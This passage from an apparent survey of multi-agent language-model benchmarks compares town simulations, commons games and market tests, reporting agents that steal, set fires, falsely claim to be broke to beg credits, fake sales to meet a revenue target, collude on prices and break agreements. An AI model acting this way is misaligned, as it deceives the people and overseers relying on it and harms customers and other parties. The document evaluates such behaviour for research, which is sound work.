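The agents were not necessarily impatient, because nobody told them how long the run would last. An agent that cares equally about every round, but believes the run has a 10% chance of ending after each one, makes the same choices as an agent with a discount factor of 0.90. It expects the run to last ten rounds on average. The agents could reasonably have guessed that the run would be short, and if it had ended after 13 rounds, those that took everything they needed would have lost nothing.

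The fast-regrowth results are also evidence against impatience as the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini's gaps at slow regrowth match those of selfish agents with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, but its gap at fast regrowth is more than three times that of selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.90. No single discount factor fits both results, for this model or for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

A simpler explanation for Grok-4.3's results is that it covers each night's need and ignores the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no scripted baseline, but one can be calculated from their equations. The script in the last row of the table stores all its surplus, requests exactly what it still lacks each night, and never contributes or switches anything off. It almost exactly reproduces Grok's gap in all five conditions. At a ratio of 1.2, it empties the reserve in round 14, and Grok's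 runs emptied it in round 14.3 on average. A very impatient optimiser might also leave these gaps.

Grok's agents did depart from the script once the reserve was empty. From then until the end of the run, the script would have needed about 112 kWh from the grid, but Grok's agents used only 28 kWh on average, presumably because they started switching off flexible demand. They could save energy, but they saved most of it too late to help the reserve.

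The prompt may have contributed to the depletion. It describes the renewable source as providing "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, and it reaches zero when nothing is left. An agent that trusted the description could expect a nearly empty reserve to recover fastest. The agent saw the expected inflow for the current round, but without a history it could not notice the decline. If correcting the description prevented the depletion, the designers would bear much of the blame.

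The sixth condition repeated the ratio of 1.2 with more reasoning effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The prompt and the payoffs were the same, so incompetence explains much of its original failure. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could be chance, and Grok's hardly changed.

The benchmarks are also limited because their agents must contribute, request and switch off the same fractions in every round, so they can't respond to a falling reserve as a real agent could. They also plan for an endless future instead of 24 rounds. The depletion was clearly avoidable, but to show that short-sightedness caused it, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a correct description of regrowth and tell some groups how long the run will last.

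### Emergence World: five towns with very different fates

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns for 15 days with ten LLM agents in each. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same everywhere. The crime figures in the table come from the company's web page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

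| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

Each row describes one run that Akkil and colleagues report as representative. They ran every town "several times", without giving a number, and say the repeats ended in broadly the same way. They make no claim about which model is better. One attack can provoke many others, so the ten agents in a town are not ten independent tests.

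An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits, and every few days the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give each other credits or steal them.

#### The harmful actions that the designers supplied

The designers wanted to create moral dilemmas, so they gave every agent tools to punch, intimidate and rob others and to set buildings on fire. They stated in the prompt and the tool descriptions that violence, theft and arson are crimes.

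Other parts of the prompt encourage these actions. Each agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching, intimidating, hugging, kissing and writing blog posts among the ways to satisfy it. According to the prompt, agents also lose energy faster if they only talk and observe. The "conflict mediator" has instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" has instructions to "take what you can". In the Grok town, the first recorded fight was between these two. The resource strategist, whose role includes destabilising rivals, then robbed the mediator.

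The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same roles and tools and committed no crimes. The violence seems to have required both a prompt that encouraged it and a model disposed to act on that prompt. Hugging was on the same list as punching, so agents had a harmless way to gain Influence, and their punches are some evidence of a harmful strategy. The punches could also be evidence of role-play, which the agents were prompted to do. Arson is harder to excuse than theft, because theft brings credits, while a fire satisfies no need described in the prompt.

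#### What the deaths show

All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, so survival was feasible under these rules. A precise feasibility calculation would need the rate at which energy falls, the price of recharging and the size of the grants.

The GPT-5-mini town therefore looks like a failure of the agents, probably caused by incompetence. Its agents committed almost no crimes and cast no votes on proposals, and Emergence AI says they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Running a script that recharges when its energy is low and votes in every grant round would show how little skill survival required.

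Agents died in the Grok town but not in the Gemini town, although both had roughly 46 crimes per day, so the crime rate alone doesn't explain the deaths. Theft may have hurt the Grok agents more if they had fewer credits to spare, or they may have neglected to recharge. The Grok agents also had a handicap, because the designers used the model's non-reasoning version. Running the same town with the theft tool switched off would show whether stealing killed the agents.

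Residents of the mixed town can vote to remove one another, and Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal. So not every loss there was a failure to find energy, but a count of survivors doesn't distinguish removal by vote from starvation.

#### Problems with the counts

The crime figures for the mixed town do not agree. The company's web page gives 352, while Akkil and colleagues list 237 in their breakdown by agent. The paper also attributes 28 fires to the agent Flora in one place and 56 in another. These differences don't change the overall conclusions, but they would matter when comparing crime rates between models.

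The mixed town was also more unequal than its Gini coefficient of 0.59 suggests when compared with the Claude town's 0.48. Akkil and colleagues include only survivors, and with three agents the coefficient can't exceed 0.67. By the usual formula, 0.59 means that one of the three survivors held about nine tenths of the credits.

Hoarding was against the rules too. An LLM classified all 70,489 logged actions and found no hoarding in any town, but the researchers say it can't detect hoarding reliably because it processes only 50 actions at a time. The result is therefore not evidence that the agents shared fairly.

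#### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The two Claude agents there committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by Kade against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so Kade hadn't faced that provocation there. The offences may have been retaliation and need not mean that Kade had learned worse norms from its neighbours.

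Grok agents changed in the other direction. Offences made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to calmer neighbours. But each model filled only two or three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and roles seem to matter a great deal. Among the three Gemini agents there, offences ranged from 0.6% to 7.8% of actions. Rotating the models through all the roles would separate the effect of the neighbours from the effect of the role.

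The Claude town also had some harmful behaviour. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the credit records and found 18 messages in which a Claude agent begged for credits and falsely said it had none. They confirmed seven such messages in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These totals overstate the number of separate lies, because a lie sent to five agents counts as five. The Grok agents also had much less time in which to lie. Still, these lies are better evidence of a harmful strategy than the punches are, because nothing in the agents' tools or roles instructed them to pretend to be broke.

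## Benchmarks and what each can test

Emergence World puts theft, arson, voting and begging into one town, so it is hard to tell why its agents died. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, can isolate collapse or hoarding more cleanly if it has:

1. *A resource that can run out.* Otherwise even the greediest agents pass, as they would have with the self-refilling store that Downes and colleagues built.
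2. *Agents whose actions affect one another.* If each agent has its own supply, the test only shows how well an agent manages alone.
3. *A known best result.* A catch of 70 fish is good if the lake could have yielded 75 and poor if it could have yielded 120.
4. *An abundance control.* This shows whether scarcity is to blame.
5. *Repeated runs.* One run can go well or badly by luck.
6. *Separate measures of survival, total output and inequality.* Total output is the same whether ten agents produce 10 units each or one produces 100 while nine starve.

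A test for hoarding also needs a stated risk and rules that let agents store more than that risk would justify.

### Learning to protect a commons

Researchers met several of these requirements before language models could play such games. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve learning agents on a grid where apples grow. A later version of the game is known as Commons Harvest. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

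| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | For ever |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A game lasts 1,000 steps. If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there until the next game.

The agents started by moving at random and learned over thousands of games. For roughly the first 900 games, they were too clumsy to do much damage, and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so good at finding apples that they had picked them all about halfway through a game. At the low point of training, they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random.

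The apples recovered after about 1,500 games because the agents learned to remove their rivals, not because they learned restraint. Each agent can fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. Apples then lasted for the whole game, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end.

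The depletion seems to result from a bad incentive, because an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and almost optimally.

Protecting the apples also increased inequality among the agents. When only one of the twelve could use the beam, it drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably, and earned more than the other eleven, who exhausted most of the map. When all twelve could use the beam, inequality was higher on maps whose rooms were easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard a room took most of the apples for a long time, and on a map with one especially fertile room, the others never caught up. The concentration therefore came partly from where the designers placed the walls and partly from which agent happened to learn first.

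Perolat and colleagues track four measures:

- *Efficiency* is the number of apples that all agents collect, divided by the number of steps.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' harvests.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their apples.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at each step.

If twelve agents hit one another with the beam a total of 120 times in a game, they lose 3,000 of their 12,000 turns, and their peace score is 9. An agent that harvests evenly throughout the game has a sustainability score of about 500, and one that runs out of apples halfway scores about 250. But an agent that picks a single apple at step 500 also scores 500, so the sustainability score is of little use without the efficiency score.

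Agents can look cooperative only because they have learned to play with one another. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests, therefore places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a version of Commons Harvest in which two agents are needed to defend a room of apples. Some tests add unfamiliar agents that harvest sustainably but do not trust their partners, and others add peaceful ones that pick too many apples.

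The scores in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) are now mainly of historical interest. The learning algorithm V-MPO scored 81 to 97 in three tests on a map with walls, but about 16 in two tests on an open map. In one of the open tests, random movement scored 10.

Language models have played the game too. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) explains that the group generally does best when agents leave the last apple on each tree and attack anyone who harvests unsustainably. A model that refuses to attack could therefore do badly even if it isn't greedy.

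### Markets in which firms can go broke

Several benchmarks from 2026 replace the shared stock with a market, where an agent fails by running out of money. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 LLMs each run a shop for six steps. At each step, a supplier offers 1,000 units of eight goods, and the shops submit sealed bids. The highest bidders get the goods and pay what they bid. Each shop then sets its prices and writes a slogan, which affects how many shoppers notice it. Shoppers buy from the cheapest shop they have noticed that still has stock. A shop goes bankrupt if its funds fall below zero.

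Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a profit of 36,589 on starting funds of 22,500, while 11 of the 20 models made less than 2,000. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the share of shops still active fell to about 40%.

The weaker models were short of goods because others outbid them. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to scarcity, but there were enough goods for everyone to trade. The shoppers wanted only 95% of what the supplier offered, and an equal share of the goods would have cost each shop 15,000 at the minimum prices, well below its starting funds.

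The worst model lost an average of 58, so most of the inactive shops were probably idle, not bankrupt. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid. It still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro for stable ordering (0.796 compared with 0.777), because an agent that hardly trades has little that can vary. Market-Bench can therefore measure exclusion from trade and the resulting inequality, but it provides little evidence about collapse.

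*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days in a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The firms negotiate by message, and each tries to maximise its own net income. Each starts with $7,000 and pays between $25 and $50 a day in fixed costs. Unsold beans eventually spoil. A firm goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero or it cannot pay a bill more than 30 days overdue.

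The benchmark's score is the net income of the roaster under test. The table shows it beside the income of the other firms, in thousands of dollars, averaged over three runs:

| Who runs the roaster | Its income | Both farmers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 10.5 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | 8.8 | 29.5 |
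| Script that trades by simple rules | 3.2 | 4.5 | 34.8 |
| Script that only waits | −2.8 | 0.7 | 14.6 |

Sonnet 5.5 came first partly by bargaining the farmers down to about $4 a kilo, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues acknowledge that its lead is largely a transfer from the farmers.

The last row shows how much the firms depend on one another. When one roaster did nothing, its rival had no competition and earned $15,700, about as much as the winning model, while the farmers and retailers earned almost nothing.

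Bankruptcy is also hard to reach in CoffeeBench. The waiting script lost $2,800 of its $7,000 in 90 days, so a roaster cannot go broke in that time just by doing nothing. Failure usually means low income.

Sugiura and colleagues estimate that a roaster could earn at most about $33,400 if it shared the beans equally with its rival. That figure assumes that farmers sell at cost and retailers buy everything, so the real limit may be much lower.

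In a separate 30-day test, both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced, and were told that profit was irrelevant. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold goods to each other at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 in revenue. Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every such offer. The target encouraged the fake sales, but both agents had to be willing to make them.

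### Price wars and price pacts

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) provides the most useful stability test for firms. It studies economic alignment, its term for AI agents keeping markets stable and honest. In its scenario "The Crash", five firms run by the same model sell an identical product for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 for each unit it buys, 2 a day in overheads and a daily charge of 5% of its cash. About 30 shoppers arrive each day, compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

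When shoppers compared three firms, 13 of 15 Gemini 3 Flash firms (87%) went bankrupt across three runs per model, compared with 10 of 15 GPT 5.4 firms (67%) and none of the 15 Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms. The rules therefore did not make bankruptcy inevitable.

The charge on cash leaves little room for mistakes. A firm that sells nothing goes bankrupt on day 51, whereas it would last 250 days if it paid only overheads. If each shopper buys one unit and the firms share the sales equally, each firm sells six units a day and needs a price of at least 1.33 to cover its costs and overheads. At Sonnet's average price of 1.94, a firm's cash would settle at about 73, down from the 500 it started with.

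Gemini's firms could follow a safer strategy when instructed. Their bankruptcy rate fell from 87% to 7% when all five were told to keep prices above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. But when shoppers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even with these instructions.

It is less clear whether the price wars were mistakes. The last surviving Gemini firm typically charged about 3.4 times the unit cost, so a firm might cut prices as a gamble on outlasting its rivals. A selfish benchmark would help to settle this, but Karten and colleagues do not calculate one.

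In Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark from Andon Labs, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Each starts with $500 and can email, trade with and pay the others. Agents have made agreements to avoid a price war. In the single-player version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs.

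In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed there with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes a report that the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle and made it the cheapest seller.

TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Vending Times also gives Opus 5's contest balance as $11,182, but TechFeed identifies that figure as Opus 5's single-player average.

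All three agents ended this contest with several times their starting money, so none was ruined. The price agreements are also a poor measure of cooperation. A price agreement resembles restraint in fishing a shared lake, because all sellers gain if they keep to it, and each can gain more by cheating. But the sellers' gain comes from their customers, who benefit when a seller breaks the agreement.

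Whether agents form pacts also seems to depend on the model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Two models equally likely to form cartels would show a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

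### The environments compared

The table compares these benchmarks with the earlier environments, including Regmi and colleagues' Pokhara town. It omits the requirement that agents affect one another because every benchmark and environment meets it.

| Environment | What can run out | Best result known | Version with plenty | Runs per condition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | Shared apples | For one agent | No | Several | No agent can starve |
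| Market-Bench | Own funds | No | No | 10 | Does not separate idle shops from bankrupt ones |
| CoffeeBench | Own cash | Rough estimate | No | 3 | Score covers one firm of six |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Own cash | No | No | One contest in July | Score is only the final balance |
| Agent Bazaar, "The Crash" | Own cash | No | No | 3 | No selfish benchmark |
| GovSim | Shared stock | Yes | No | 5 | No discussion before the first harvest |
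| SovSim | Shared pool | Yes | No | 5 | Efficiency score uses the wrong ideal |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Shared lake, own savings | Yes | Yes | 5 per model | "Intact" groups may have exiled members |
| Pokhara town | Own money | No | No | 91 in all | Little to spend money on |
| The Energy Society | Own energy | Upper limit | Yes | 5 | Fee test changes two things at once |
| Shared energy reserve | Shared reserve | Approximately | Yes | 10 | Misleading description of regrowth |
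| Emergence World | Own energy and credits | No | No | One reported | Inequality figure leaves out the dead |

GovSim-SelfGovern and the energy reserve are the best starting points for studying resource collapse because only they combine a shared stock that overuse can exhaust, a best result that researchers can calculate, and a version with plentiful resources. "The Crash" is better for studying bankruptcy, and would be much more informative if it had a version with plentiful shoppers or no charge on cash.

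None of these environments is a good test of hoarding. Market-Bench charges shops for holding stock, CoffeeBench limits storage and lets beans spoil, and "The Crash" takes 5% of a firm's cash every day. If agents in these markets do not hoard, these rules may be the reason. The Pokhara town has no such limits, but it also has no stated risk.

### Prompts, familiar games and small samples

Even a well-designed benchmark tests a model together with its prompt and software. In CoffeeBench's revenue test, adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fake sales, ended the inflated trades between the two GPT-6 Astra roasters in all three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of $5,577 in CoffeeBench with one software harness and $12,194 with another, although its results with the second varied widely.

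One remedy is to vary the pressure and keep the task the same. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) does this in a benchmark with 828 cases. The pressure to act unsafely comes from a user's request, another party or the agent's own performance target. The paper reports that agents could break the rules even when nobody asked them to.

A model may also recognise the game. The GovSim paper has been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned from it that taking half the fish is safe. A researcher could check this with a lake that holds 120 fish, where the remaining stock grows by only half after each harvest. The safe catch is then 40 fish, or 8 for each of five agents. Agents that followed the old rule and took half would shrink the stock by a quarter every round.

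Agents may also behave differently if they know nothing is at stake. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the Arena agents knew they were in a simulation. They may have broken agreements they would keep in a real business, much as people bluff in poker. But Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models can tell simulation from reality reliably enough for anyone to count on them to behave better in a real business.

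Three runs are too few to rule out rare disasters. If a model ruins its economy in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that it won't do so in any of three runs. Small samples also make rankings uncertain. Sonnet 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra in CoffeeBench by about $1,600, but Sonnet's results had a standard deviation of $3,500. The trading script's results varied by a similar amount, so there is little evidence that the models ranked just below the script are worse than it.

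Short runs can miss slow failures. The six steps of Market-Bench do not show whether inequality would level off or keep rising. Karten and colleagues trained a small model to stabilise "The Crash" in 32-day runs, but a firm that never bought or sold anything would have survived all of them if they used the standard starting cash and charges. Misconduct can also take time to appear. Ling and colleagues found that some agents followed the rules at first and began to break them as the pressure to perform grew.

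A single score may not show whether one firm did well at the expense of others. In CoffeeBench, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the six firms together earned $10,000 less when Sonnet ran the roaster. Their incomes were also less equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.43, compared with 0.29 with Astra.

Agent Bazaar's overall score averages stability, honesty, welfare and profit, each measured relative to the best model tested. A model's score can therefore change when another model is added to the comparison, even if its own firms go bankrupt just as often as before. Bankruptcy rates are easier to interpret. Benchmarks could also publish every agent's final balance and the round in which any agent dropped out. Readers could then see which agents were ruined and include them when calculating inequality.
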